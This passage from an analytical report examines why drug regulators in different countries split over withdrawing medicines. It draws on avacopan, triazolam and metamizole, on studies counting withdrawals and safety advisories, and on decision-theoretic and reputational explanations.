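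Most of the known liver deaths happened in Japan, so the case for removing avacopan ought to be strongest there. But removal may also be hardest there, because so many patients use the drug. When Japan approved avacopan, Kissei estimated that more than 10,000 people in the country had the disease, and about 8,500 took the drug in a single year.

The regulators did differ in judgement on a smaller question, how often to test patients' livers. Japan and the EMA wanted tests every two weeks for everyone in the first three months. The US label, updated on 29 May, called for tests every four weeks and suggested tests every two weeks only for patients of Japanese descent. Canada also wanted more frequent tests for patients of Japanese descent. The agencies had similar reports but weighed them differently, perhaps because North American doctors had seen few of the worst cases.

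### Patients already taking the drug

Patients and doctors objected to losing one of the few treatments for the disease. Amgen's filing included testimony from both groups, according to Fierce Pharma's *Amgen hands in data package in hopes of FDA hearing*. Glen, a patient Amgen quoted, had developed osteoporosis and diabetes after years on steroids. A company will naturally choose patients who did well, but the FDA also accepted that there were few alternatives and that many patients tolerate steroids badly. In Japan, patient groups complained that newspapers and television stressed the number of deaths without explaining how few treatments there were, according to FACTA's *血管炎薬「タブネオス」危険報道が一人歩き／患者団体が怒りの声！* (2026).

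Before the MHRA decided, the charity Vasculitis UK was working with Britain's National Health Service on guidelines for doctors whose patients would lose the drug if it were withdrawn, according to Wexler in *UK advocates prepare for potential withdrawal of AAV therapy*.

The EMA made the least allowance for patients already taking avacopan. It advised doctors to switch them to suitable alternatives and to keep testing their livers until they stopped taking the drug, but it set no period during which they could still get it. In practice patients had some warning, because almost six weeks passed between the committee's recommendation and the Commission's decision.

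Britain's MHRA suspended supply to new patients at once but gave existing patients six months, and the company guaranteed that stocks would last. The MHRA plans to revoke the authorisation only at the end of that period. Canada took a similar approach but organised the details more closely. Health Canada had Vifor and its Canadian distributor, Otsuka, draw up a plan under which patients could usually keep their own pharmacy. Through its support programme, Otsuka contacts patients' doctors and asks them to choose another treatment for each patient by 22 May 2027.

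Patients who have taken avacopan for several months have passed the most dangerous period, which is one reason to keep supplying existing patients for six months after deciding that the drug's benefits no longer outweigh its risks. All the cases of vanishing bile duct syndrome in Amgen's database occurred within 90 days of the first dose, so a ban on new patients prevents most of the worst liver injuries. Another reason to continue supply is that, if the drug does work, stopping it suddenly could cause a relapse that permanently damages a kidney or lung.

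Six months is also long enough for many patients to finish treatment, which lasted a year in ADVOCATE. If doctors follow the same schedule and patients start at a steady rate, about half of those on the drug when the ban takes effect will complete their course before supplies end. Patients who began in the last few weeks before the ban have the least to gain from the extra time, because their riskiest months are still ahead. The British and Canadian plans let them continue with liver tests, though a regulator could reasonably have moved them off the drug first.

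## How often regulators split, from triazolam and metamizole to 462 withdrawn products

Troglitazone, rosiglitazone and avacopan became well known partly because regulators treated them differently, so they can't show how often regulators disagree. Measuring that means starting with every drug that any country has withdrawn and checking what the other countries did. The counts so far suggest that different outcomes are normal, but it is much harder to tell how many of them were splits on the same evidence.

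### Few withdrawn drugs leave every market

Onakpoya and colleagues made the broadest count, looking for every product that a company or regulator withdrew because of harm between 1953 and 2013. Of the 462 products they found, only 43 (9%) were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 (39%) were withdrawn in one country only and the other 240 in two or more countries but not worldwide.

Regulators must have split over fewer than the 91% of withdrawn products that fall outside the group of 43, because companies sold many of these products in only a few countries. When a product sold only in France leaves the French market, other regulators have nothing to decide. The researchers excluded 75 products that companies had dropped for commercial reasons but kept those that companies had withdrawn over safety without an order, so in some cases no regulator made a decision.

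The count also doesn't show that regulators had the same data. A country that acted ten years after the first withdrawal could have had ten more years of reports. Most first withdrawals rested on case reports alone. Two careful regulators can easily interpret case reports differently, so frequent disagreement is plausible, but a regulator on another continent may never have heard of the cases.

Some countries also had little capacity to make a decision. Africa's 54 countries together withdrew only 63 of the products, and the World Health Organization considered that 39% of African countries lacked adequate regulatory capacity. If a drug stays on sale because nobody reviewed it, that isn't evidence that regulators weighed the risk differently.

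An earlier study by the same researchers, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), comes closer to counting splits. It examined 95 drugs withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. Twenty-six (27%) were withdrawn everywhere they had been sold, three times the share in the larger study. Regulators may agree more readily once a drug has killed people, though companies may also be quicker to withdraw such a drug everywhere. Another 16 drugs (17%) stayed on sale in some countries after at least two others had withdrawn them. The researchers counted only the cases they could identify, so the real number is probably higher.

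The newest count, in *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026), compares the United States with the EU. It lists 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026, with 88 classed as discontinued by the manufacturer and 78 as withdrawn by the FDA. Fifteen of those 78 (19%) were still on sale in at least one EU country. That figure may overstate disagreement between regulators, because a drug counts even if only one of the 27 countries still sells it, and some may remain on sale under old national authorisations that nobody has re-examined. But 130 of the 166 drugs did not appear in the European databases. Some may have lost their authorisations there, while others may never have had one.

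The two studies give similar figures, 17% and 19%, but they measured different things, so the similarity is probably a coincidence. In both, the outcome for at least one in six drugs differed between places. Neither study checked whether the regulators had the same evidence.

*New drug submissions in Canada* examined 15 drugs that had failed to win approval from Health Canada, either because the agency rejected them or because the company abandoned its application. The FDA had reviewed seven of them and approved all seven. The researchers could compare the companies' submissions in five cases, and in four of those the two agencies had received similar information. This suggests that regulators who disagree have often received similar information. But the study included only drugs that had failed in Canada, so it can't be used to estimate a general rate of disagreement, and a decision to approve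 a drug differs from a decision to withdraw one.

### Withdrawn drugs on essential-medicines lists

Many countries publish a list of essential medicines that their health systems should make available first. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* (Charles, Onakpoya and colleagues, 2019) compared 137 of these lists with the 462 withdrawn products. It found 97 medicines that at least one country had withdrawn and at least one other still listed. All but one of the lists contained between one and 44 of these medicines, with a median of five.

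Eleven of the 97 had left the market worldwide. One of these, the antipsychotic thioridazine, can disturb heart rhythm and was on 39 lists. Rosiglitazone, which the United States had kept on the market, was on 18.

Many of the listings behind these figures were probably oversights. Portugal's list, last updated in 2011, included laropiprant, which left the market worldwide in 2013. In other cases the country that removed the drug was the exception. Bangladesh banned the antibiotic neomycin in 1982, but 105 countries still list it, and the researchers acknowledged that those countries may have good reason.

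The researchers also counted a regulator's refusal to approve a drug as a withdrawal. They included the painkiller diclofenac because the Philippines and Norway had refused it in the 1980s, even though Norway approved it in 2006 and almost 90% of the countries list it. The study is better evidence that countries neglect their lists than that their regulators disagree.

### Warnings differ too

Regulators withdraw few drugs, so counting withdrawals misses most of their safety decisions. Researchers in Australia and Canada compared a milder action, the safety advisory, which tells doctors or the public about a newly recognised harm. They found 1,441 advisories issued by four regulators between 2007 and 2016, covering 680 risks, each a particular harm from a particular drug. The table gives the share of risks that each regulator warned about, counting only drugs approved in its own country,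 as reported in *MHRA More Likely Than Other Regulators to Issue a Safety Advisory* (Brennan, 2019).

| Regulator | Risks it warned about | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA (UK) | 344 of 657 | 52.4% |
| Health Canada | 317 of 635 | 49.9% |
| FDA (US) | 265 of 647 | 41.0% |
| Therapeutic Goods Administration (Australia) | 183 of 619 | 29.6% |

The University of British Columbia, whose researchers took part, announced that the four regulators' decisions to warn were consistent only 10% of the time. *Communicating post-market safety risks of medicines with regulatory safety advisories* (Bhasale, 2021) reported that, for drugs approved in all four countries, all four regulators had warned about 40 of 573 risks, or 7%.

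That is still more agreement than chance would produce. If the regulators had decided independently at the rates in the table, all four would have warned about no more than 3% of the risks. The 7% also leaves out every risk that all four considered too minor for an advisory, because the researchers could count only risks that at least one regulator had warned about. Including those agreements would raise the figure, perhaps by a lot.

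Gerald Dal Pan, who headed the FDA's surveillance office, objected that advisories are optional. Regulators announce new risks mainly by changing a drug's label, and each has its own rules for when to add an advisory. Two agencies could therefore agree about a risk while only one issued an advisory. Dal Pan added that agencies share information to understand each other's reasons and don't aim for the same outcome.

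The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain everything. Bhasale also studied the 173 new drugs that Australia approved between 2010 and 2016. At least one of the four regulators had issued advisories on 73 safety concerns about these drugs, and Australia had warned about only 20.5% of them. Neither how serious the harm was nor how important the label change was clearly explained which concerns Australia didn't warn about. A shortage of staff might explain the gaps. Bhasale suggested that smaller agencies rely on the FDA and the EMA to find problems and decide on a response.

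Even when all four regulators issued a warning, they didn't always give doctors the same message. Perry, Bhasale and colleagues compared the advisories on the 40 shared risks in *Safety warnings on the same harmful effects of medicines*. All four regulators mentioned deaths for eight of the risks, and only some did for another 18. In the summer of 2011, the American, British and Australian regulators treated the link between pioglitazone and bladder cancer, one of the 40 risks, as confirmed, while Health Canada described it as still under investigation.

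Agreement between regulators can also be misleading. *Characterization of the safety notes of pharmaceutical products* (Pérez-Salazar, Yataco-Camarena and Rodríguez-Tanta, 2026) found that the regulators of Peru and Chile had based their safety notes mainly on FDA alerts. If three countries warn about a drug because one did the analysis and the others adopted it, their agreement is little more evidence than one regulator's opinion.

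### Why Britain once withdrew twice as many drugs as the United States

Between 1971 and 1992, more than twice as many new prescription drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons in Britain as in the United States. In *A comparative analysis of drug safety withdrawals* (2005), the sociologists John Abraham and Courtney Davis counted these withdrawals and considered five possible explanations for the difference. Each explanation would leave different evidence in the regulators' files, as the table shows.

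| Hypothesis | What the files should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Britain approved more new drugs | Both countries later withdrew a similar share of the drugs they had approved |
| Companies took their less safe drugs to Britain first | No American application, or only a late one, for many of the drugs |
| British regulators were better at spotting harm after approval | Drugs on sale in both countries that only Britain withdrew |
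| The FDA was slow, so it could learn from harm in Europe | American applications still undecided when news of the harm arrived |
| The FDA had stricter standards before approval | Applications that the FDA had refused or held up over safety |

To decide between them, Abraham and Davis interviewed regulators and company scientists and studied documents that nobody outside governments and companies had seen. They obtained some of these documents by filing appeals and threatening to sue. The project focused on about 20 withdrawals, according to their summary of it.

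They concluded that the fifth explanation was the main one. The FDA's reviews took longer, but they kept out drugs that Britain approved and later had to withdraw. *Deficits, expectations and paradigms in British and American drug safety assessment* describes several anti-inflammatory painkillers that Britain approved and the FDA refused on safety grounds. Britain then withdrew them for the same reasons.

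This finding means that Britain's higher count of withdrawals reflected weaker checks before approval rather than greater caution afterwards. Some drugs withdrawn only in Britain had never been sold in the United States, because the FDA had decided against them years earlier.

*International and temporal comparative analysis of UK and US drug safety regulation* (2020) extended the comparison to 1993–2004, a period that includes the troglitazone case, and found that the pattern had changed. US withdrawals rose dramatically, and the FDA became much more likely to leave a drug on sale after Britain had withdrawn it for safety reasons. The article attributed both changes to the FDA's regulatory culture, arguing that after pro-industry political reforms in the early 1990s, American officials interpreted signs of harm more leniently and approved more unsafe drugs. Britain changed less because its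 regulators had been fairly permissive all along.

The article presented this as support for corporate bias theory, which holds that regulators tend to favour the industry's interests over patients'. It recommended that both countries move towards the American approach of 1971–1992.

Faster FDA approval may also explain the rise in American withdrawals. When the FDA was slow, a dangerous drug often reached European patients first, and its harm could become known before the FDA decided whether to approve it. Once the FDA sped up, more Americans were among the first to take new drugs, so American withdrawals would have risen even if officials judged the evidence as before. The argument about culture is stronger on why the FDA left drugs on sale after Britain had withdrawn them. Faster approval can't explain that change so easily, and the hearing that American law offers companies can't explain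 it either, because companies had the same right in the earlier period.

The numbers are small, however. If two equally strict countries made 20 withdrawals between them, chance alone would produce a split of 14 to 6 or wider about one time in nine. The case histories therefore matter more than the totals, but they depend on the researchers' judgement of what officials should have concluded at the time. Comparing withdrawals also leaves out the harm that strictness can do. The FDA's slower reviews kept some unsafe drugs from Americans, but they must also have delayed some useful ones, and no count includes the patients who went without them.

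### Triazolam: safe as labelled or unsafe as used

Triazolam, a sleeping pill that the American company Upjohn sold as Halcion, is an exception to the earlier pattern. Britain suspended it in October 1991, while the supposedly stricter FDA kept it on sale.

Triazolam is a benzodiazepine, like Valium. The body eliminates it quickly, so it causes less grogginess in the morning. Britain approved it in 1978. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Halcion* (1997), a Dutch psychiatrist described patients with depression, amnesia, hallucinations and anxiety in 1979, and the Netherlands suspended the drug. Its manufacturer, Upjohn, withdrew it there the next year rather than accept possible restrictions. The United States approved it in 1982.

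The British review of triazolam began after Upjohn disclosed in June 1991 that its summary of Study 321, a test of how well prisoners tolerated the drug, omitted some of the side effects they had reported. Upjohn called this a "transcription error", according to the Pink Sheet (1991). British officials reanalysed the safety data and suspended the licences. According to Deseret News' *britain bans halcion and related drugs* (1991), the health department said that triazolam caused memory loss and depression much more often than other sleeping pills. Upjohn replied that no scientific or medical evidence justified the withdrawal.

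Several bodies reviewed the drug over the next six years. The table combines the Institute of Medicine's account with the British health minister's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1993).

| Body | Date | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| European Community's medicines committee | October and December 1991 | Safe as labelled, at no more than 0.25 mg for no more than ten days |
| FDA's outside advisers | May 1992 | Safe and effective at 0.25 mg, or 0.125 mg for older people |
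| Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines and Medicines Commission | By June 1993 | Both advised revoking the 0.25 mg licences but disagreed about 0.125 mg |
| Panel appointed under Britain's Medicines Act | By June 1993 | Benefits outweigh risks at both doses |
| British licensing authority | June 1993 | Risks outweigh benefits; all licences revoked |
| FDA task force | May 1996 | Safe and effective when doctors follow the label |
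| Institute of Medicine | November 1997 | No clear evidence of greater risk than similar drugs |

Britain's decision was closer than the ban suggests, since one of its three advisory bodies sided with Upjohn and the other two disagreed about the lower dose. Norway, Denmark, Brazil and Argentina also removed triazolam, while Canada and the United States lowered the recommended dose and shortened the recommended length of treatment.

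The British and American reviewers had largely the same information. The FDA had the original trial data entered into a new database, and its staff judged the new figures valid. The Institute of Medicine had the British regulator's letter to Upjohn and the reports of the British and European committees. However, according to the Pink Sheet, the consumer group Public Citizen complained that the FDA's advisers did not discuss Study 321 or Britain's reasons for the ban when they met in 1992.

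On the error, the FDA's task force concluded that the agency should have treated Upjohn's actions as material, meaning important enough to affect a decision, but that this alone did not break the law. The drug's safety was a separate question, on which the reviewers had two kinds of evidence that supported different conclusions.

In triazolam's first six years on the American market, the FDA received 174 spontaneous reports of amnesia with the drug, compared with three for temazepam, a similar sleeping pill. Doctors had written about ten million more prescriptions for triazolam, but that difference was too small to explain the gap. After adjusting for publicity, reporting practices and other factors, an FDA analyst still found 26 times as many reports of amnesia for triazolam as for temazepam, and eight times as many of depression.

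The FDA's epidemiologists saw a warning in these figures, but the division responsible for the drug thought bad publicity had led people to report more. The seizure result supported the division's doubts, because the adjusted ratio was also as high as 26 even though benzodiazepines normally prevent seizures. Stopping them suddenly can provoke a seizure, so the figure doesn't prove that the reports were unreliable, but it is a reason to distrust the size of the ratios. FDA offices disagreed in much the same way over rosiglitazone 15 years later.

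The Institute of Medicine reanalysed 25 placebo-controlled trials of triazolam and found no clear evidence that it was more dangerous than similar drugs. But the trials were too small to detect rare reactions, and they excluded many of the patients who might have been most vulnerable. Many people took triazolam at higher doses and for much longer than the label advised, which the institute offered as another reason for the conflict. A Canadian survey found that the average length of use was 1.7 years.

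That explanation supports the British ban at least as much as the American decision. If patients took the drug for a year or more regardless of the label, the finding that it was safe for ten days did not apply to them. The British licensing authority had considered limits on the dose, the length of treatment and the drug's availability, but decided that none would protect patients adequately "in normal use". The American reviewers judged triazolam when taken as directed. But people also overused other sleeping pills, so overuse alone can't explain why triazolam led to so many more reports than temazepam. Either triazolam did more harm when overused, or publicity inflated the reports even after the adjustment.

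Abraham sharply criticised the American reviewers in *Drug safety and the safety of patients*, arguing that the FDA's advisers preferred whichever kind of evidence favoured triazolam. They gave priority to anecdotal evidence from everyday use when considering whether the drug worked, Abraham argued, and to controlled trials when considering whether it was safe. This is a good objection to the 1992 meeting, but it has less force against the Institute of Medicine, which used controlled trials to judge the drug's benefits too.

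The general explanation from culture does not work well here either. In *International Comparative Analysis and Explanation in Medical Sociology*, Abraham and Sheppard considered whether the media, the threat of lawsuits or the politics of deregulation explained the split, and thought all three unlikely. They attributed it mainly to how each agency's organisation of its work affected its analysis of the safety data. The dispute inside the FDA fits this view, since the outcome depended partly on which office's reading of the reports prevailed.

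### Metamizole: banned, readmitted and banned again

Metamizole, a painkiller also known as dipyrone, has divided regulators for even longer. In rare cases it causes a dangerous loss of the white blood cells that fight infection. Onakpoya and colleagues traced the first recorded death to 1952, but the first countries to withdraw the drug, Norway and Sweden, did so only in 1974. Some others followed much later, while many kept it on sale with a changed label. Bindel and Seifert use metamizole as their example of a drug banned in the United States but available elsewhere.

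Some researchers have reported that the frequency of the blood disorder varies from country to country, but this remains controversial. If they are right, a ban in one country and continued sale in another could both be sensible. If the risk is the same everywhere, regulators must differ in how they estimate it or in how much they think the drug is worth to patients who could take another painkiller.

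Sweden reversed its decision on metamizole twice, readmitting the drug in 1995 and withdrawing it again in 1999. A researcher comparing Sweden with a country that had always sold the drug would have found a split in 1990, none in 1997 and a split again in 2000. Most international counts miss these reversals because they record only whether a country ever withdrew a drug, or whether the drug is on sale at the time of the count.

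## What explains the splits

When Sweden twice reversed its decision on metamizole, its regulators may have changed their minds about how dangerous the drug was or about how much patients needed it. Outside observers can't tell which from the reversals alone. A simple decision model separates the two explanations and narrows down what regulators with the same evidence could disagree about.

### When halting a drug makes sense

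Suppose doctors suspect that a drug causes a serious injury. Let p be the probability that they are right, and H the number of injuries per 10,000 patients if they are. Let B be what those patients would lose by switching to the best alternative, measured in equally serious injuries. A regulator should halt the drug when

p × H > B

or, put another way, when p is greater than B/H. That ratio is the regulator's threshold. B takes the alternative's own side effects into account, so the threshold falls when a safer alternative comes on the market.

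Suppose regulators X and Y both put p at 30% and H at 10, so they expect the drug to cause 3 injuries per 10,000 patients. X's patients can switch to a close substitute, which would do as much harm as 1 injury per 10,000. Y's patients have only an older, weaker pill, and switching to it would do as much harm as 5. X therefore halts the drug and Y leaves it on sale, and neither has made a mistake. Since X would halt the drug at any p above 10% and Y only at a p above 50%, a new study would end the split only if it moved their shared estimate below 10% or above 50%.

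Now suppose both regulators have a threshold of 50% but different experience. X has seen several related drugs turn out to be safe, and puts the odds that this one is harmful at 1 to 4, or 20%. Y has just removed a related drug and puts the odds at 1 to 1. Both then read a study whose results are three times as likely if the harm is real as if it isn't. They agree about the study, so each multiplies its odds by three, following Bayes' rule. X arrives at 3 to 4, or 43%, and keeps the drug, while Y arrives at 3 to 1, or 75%, and halts it. A second independent study of the same strength would take X to 69%, and X would halt the drug too.

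Regulators can also wait for more evidence. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should withhold treatment. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, and between the two, the doctor should test first. Both the EMA and the FDA chose to wait on rosiglitazone in 2007, while the RECORD trial was still running. Waiting for a trial makes sense only if its result could change the decision, and RECORD's design made that doubtful.

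Regulators often disagree about the size of a harm, but the model treats a harm only as real or not. By 1999 everyone agreed that troglitazone could cause liver failure. David Graham of the FDA put the risk at one in 1,800 and the company put it at one in 45,000, or 5.6 and 0.2 cases per 10,000 patients. A regulator who gave Graham's figure a one-in-five chance of being right, and otherwise believed the company, should have expected about 1.3 cases per 10,000, roughly six times the company's figure. The worst plausible estimate contributes most of the average, so a regulator can doubt an alarming analysis and still have good reason to act on it.

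### What shared evidence ought to do

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their final probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those final probabilities must be equal, even when each person has seen information that the other has not. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because each person must know the other's figure, know that the other knows theirs, know that the other knows that, and so on without end.

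The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that, as a matter of common knowledge, contains the truth. One person's information divides this set into pieces, and that person's probability for the event must be the same number, q₁, in every piece, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. The probability over the whole set is therefore also q₁. The same argument gives q₂ for the other person. But two people with the same prior must assign the event the same probability over the whole set, so q₁ equals q₂.

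Aumann illustrated the result with a coin of unknown bias, which each person tosses once in private. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, and the one who sees tails puts it at one-third. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both revise their figure to one-half. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, a figure of two-thirds could come from one toss or four, so they may have to keep announcing revised figures until the figures match.

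Two agencies that have shared their files may still act differently because they started with different priors or because one has private information. If neither is true, and both reason correctly and know each other's conclusions, the theorem implies that they agree about the probability. Their disagreement must then be about the stakes, meaning what patients would lose or which mistake would be worse.

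Real agencies rarely meet the conditions of Aumann's agreement theorem. Their priors come partly from experience, and French officials in 2011 had just been through the Mediator scandal, while their colleagues elsewhere had not. Aumann discussed the economist John Harsanyi's view that people with identical information have no rational basis for different probabilities, but he acknowledged that people who respect each other often disagree "heartily". He suggested that this could be reconciled with Harsanyi's view if each person thinks the other has a systematic bias.

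Agencies also seldom publish a probability. They announce whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, which reveals only whether their estimate is above or below a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, an agency that thinks a harm 5% likely and one that thinks it 43% likely will issue the same statement. Even agencies that exchange exact figures may still disagree. In another of Aumann's examples, one person's probability is a half and the other's is a third, and each knows the other's figure. They can go on differing because one of them isn't sure that the other knows.

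Offices within the same agency can also disagree. Two FDA offices had the same data on rosiglitazone and years to argue about it, but according to Pouwels and van Grootheest, neither had changed its view by 2010. Private information can hardly explain their disagreement.

### Different readings of the same data

Agencies can start from the same prior and disagree about how strongly a study supports the harm. Suppose two agencies both start at odds of 1 to 2 that a drug causes a harm. One thinks the study's results are three times as likely if the harm is real as if it isn't, and ends at 60%. The other distrusts the study's design, thinks the results are only 1.2 times as likely, and ends at 38%. The dispute over triazolam was largely of this kind, since some FDA staff thought the many amnesia reports reflected the drug's effects and others thought they reflected publicity.

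Differences in method alone can lead regulators to different conclusions, as a dispute between two food agencies shows. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and its French counterpart, ANSES, assessed bisphenol A, a chemical in food packaging, over the same period. ANSES concluded in 2011 that it might endanger the foetuses of pregnant women exposed to it. EFSA concluded in 2015 that it posed no risk to anyone at current levels of exposure. Rimkutė's *Organizational reputation and risk regulation* traces the split through documents, 13 interviews and a public meeting.

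EU law obliged the two agencies to resolve their differences or explain them jointly. They met, kept their positions and explained why they differed. ANSES had used a decision tree to pick out key studies, while EFSA had weighed the whole body of evidence. The agencies were also answering different questions, so sharing the data could not produce agreement. ANSES had asked whether the chemical could cause harm (the question behind p in the model), without estimating how likely people were to suffer it (H).

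The agencies' explanation does not cover why each chose its method. A regulator that already wants to withdraw a drug may prefer a method that justifies withdrawal, so a documented difference in method is not always the cause of a split.

### Different patients and different alternatives

Differences in local conditions can make both regulators right, as with Denmark and Britain over AstraZeneca's vaccine. The test is whether each agency would have made the other's decision in the other's circumstances. Denmark's health authority apparently would have, since its head, Søren Brostrøm, said he would have used the vaccine in a severe outbreak.

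A change in the available alternatives can change a decision within weeks. In 2010 the FDA halted use of Rotarix, a vaccine against a stomach virus in infants, after pig-virus DNA was found in it. One reason for the halt was that doctors could use a rival vaccine, RotaTeq. Then RotaTeq's maker found fragments of pig-virus DNA in its own product, and the FDA lifted the halt on Rotarix. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treated the reversal as a sign of confusion and questioned whether the vaccines were safe. The reversal looks more sensible under the model, because once the substitute had a similar fault, switching offered little protection, and halting both vaccines would have left infants exposed to the disease.

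Rosiglitazone was different because an alternative, pioglitazone, was on sale in both Europe and the United States. The EMA and the FDA disagreed about whether some patients needed a second glitazone, which is a judgement about the drug's benefit rather than a difference between the two markets. At most one agency could be right, but nobody had run the trial that would have settled the question.

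### Which mistake is worse

A regulator can wrongly leave a harmful drug on sale or wrongly remove a useful one. In the basic model, injuries from either mistake count equally. If a regulator counts injuries from a drug it left on sale as twice as bad, its threshold for withdrawal falls from 50% to 25%. Pouwels and van Grootheest called the weighing of benefits and risks "mainly a subjective decision".

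*Drug Evaluations* makes a long-standing criticism of the FDA, that American drug testing concentrates on keeping out unsafe or ineffective drugs and largely ignores the patients who go without good ones. If the FDA took the same attitude to drugs already on sale, it should have been quick to remove them, but it kept troglitazone, triazolam and rosiglitazone when other regulators did not. An agency can evidently be strict before approval and lenient afterwards, perhaps because patients already taking a drug can complain when it is removed.

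Two FDA offices disagreed over rosiglitazone partly because they differed on how much proof of harm was needed to act. In 2007 the surveillance office conceded that the data did not definitively prove a risk to the heart, but it thought the possible harm was serious enough to outweigh the doubt. The two offices could therefore have agreed on how likely the drug was to cause harm and still given opposite advice.

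Many people believe that Europe is generally more cautious than America. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel argued that the United States had stricter health, safety and environmental rules than Europe until about 1990, and that Europe's rules have usually been stricter since. An essay in The Regulatory Review made the same case and listed the criteria for approving new drugs among the areas where America had once been stricter.

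Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tested the idea on a random sample of risks instead of famous cases. They collected almost 12,000 mentions of risks from published lists, cut these to 2,878 by merging duplicates and removing unsuitable entries, and drew 100 at random. For every year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if Europe regulated it more strictly, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if the two were equal or the comparison was unclear.

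The average over the whole period was close to zero. Europe became slightly stricter after 1990, but by 2004 its lead was less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. The table shows how the 100 risks divided.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
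| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

The method was biased towards finding parity, because the researchers scored a tie whenever they lacked information, and they found no rules for 12 risks. They also compared rules as written, not as enforced, and gave trivial and grave risks equal weight. Medicines and medical treatment, one of their 18 categories, showed no significant difference, but that category probably contained only a few of the 100 risks.

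In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013), Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues answered critics who thought this approach missed the overall pattern by focusing on details. They reported that only 5% of the sampled risks showed a full reversal from stricter American regulation to stricter European regulation. In their case studies, Europe became stricter about genetically modified food and toxic chemicals, while the United States became stricter about mad cow disease, tobacco and fine particle pollution. They attributed these differences to particular crises and institutions rather than national temperament.

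The drug cases fit that conclusion. The EMA was stricter about rosiglitazone in 1999 and 2010, but the FDA was stricter about combining it with insulin in 2007 and about Ixchiq in 2025. These are also famous cases, so they are enough to rule out the claim that one side is always stricter, but not to establish which side is stricter more often.

### Legal powers and company conduct

Legal powers affect which options a regulator has. The drug in the earlier example is expected to cause 3 injuries per 10,000 patients. If, on the same scale, 90% of patients would lose 1 by switching and the other 10% would lose 5, the average loss would be 1.4, so halting the drug for everyone would gain 1.6. Confining it to the 10% who need it would gain slightly more, 1.8. Two agencies with identical beliefs and values could split because only one had a reliable way to restrict the drug.

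But restriction does worse than a complete halt if more than one in nine of the patients who should have switched get the drug anyway. This is why it mattered so much in 2010 that European doctors were giving rosiglitazone to patients with heart disease, and why the FDA relied on a programme with enrolment and certified pharmacies.

The FDA had not always had such tools. Carpenter (2006), in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*, described its sanctions against companies as "brute, not nuanced". If a company failed to carry out a promised study, the agency could only suspend the drug's approval, not fine the company or restrict its advertising. By September 2004, companies had not started 68% of the 1,191 studies they had promised. Because suspending approval hurts patients, an agency in that position will often impose no penalty. Congress gave the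 FDA stronger powers in 2007, so this argument explains more about troglitazone than about rosiglitazone in 2010.

The law can also make a halt take more time and staff. That extra work adds to the right-hand side of the model, so an agency that must offer a hearing needs a higher probability of harm before it acts. The FDA's drug centre evidently thought acting on avacopan was worth the effort, and in that case the law delayed the result without changing the agency's opinion.

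How much the law matters depends on the company. Warner-Lambert and Amgen had the same right to a hearing, but Warner-Lambert gave up troglitazone on the day the FDA asked, while Amgen fought to keep avacopan. Companies also know things that regulators don't. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a regulator deciding whether to approve a product from a better-informed firm, which can run public experiments first. In the model, when the testing period is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large firms, for which experiments are cheap, and to reject good ones from small firms.

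Their model concerns approval, but the same imbalance of knowledge can cause splits after approval. ChemoCentryx kept its first analysis of avacopan from the FDA for more than five years. If one regulator had learned of it and another had not, they would have seemed to disagree about the drug when they had different evidence.

### Reputation and politics

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter developed the best-known theory of how reputation shapes drug regulation. An agency's reputation is what its audiences believe about its special abilities and duties. Maor's *Taking Stock* lists four aspects of it: whether the agency does its job, whether it protects the people it serves, whether it has the necessary expertise, and whether it follows proper procedure. A strong reputation brings allies and independence, so officials try to protect it. Carpenter advises anyone trying to explain a regulator's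 behaviour to "look at the audience, and look at the threats".

Withdrawing a drug can help an agency's reputation by showing concern for patients, but hurt it by suggesting that the original approval was a mistake. Carpenter argued in 2006 that this gave the FDA's Office of New Drugs a conflict of interest. The office approved drugs and also had legal authority over them afterwards, while the epidemiologists who studied the drugs' harms were consultants with little power. Graham had told the Senate in 2004 that the division that approves a drug "regards it as its own child". John Nestor, an FDA medical officer, had made a similar complaint to Congress in 1963.

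Carpenter admitted that the effect of reputation was "certainly difficult to prove". The two FDA offices took the positions on rosiglitazone that the theory predicts. But the EMA's committee, which had recommended authorising the drug and backed its renewal in March 2010, recommended suspending it six months later. The FDA's drug centre also turned against its own approval of avacopan. That may have been easier because the agency could say that the company had deceived it, though the evidence against the trial was reason enough.

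Moshe Maor's *Organizational Reputations and the Observability of Public Warnings in 10 Pharmaceutical Markets* (2011) examined media coverage of regulators' errors from 1975 to 2004 in Britain, Ireland, Germany, Switzerland, Israel, South Africa, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. Maor expected the media to pay the least attention to errors by regulators known for their scientific expertise in evaluating new drugs, or by regulators that followed those agencies' decisions, and the most attention to errors by regulators known mainly for protecting public safety.

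The results supported this prediction. Maor concluded that they undermined Carpenter's assumption that a regulator can never recover the reputation it loses by approving a truly dangerous drug. A regulator that can recover its reputation has less reason to defend a bad approval. The study explains how the media cover errors, not how regulators decide, so it can't show that reputation caused any particular split. It does suggest that a small agency might prefer to copy the FDA or the EMA because a shared mistake attracts less attention.

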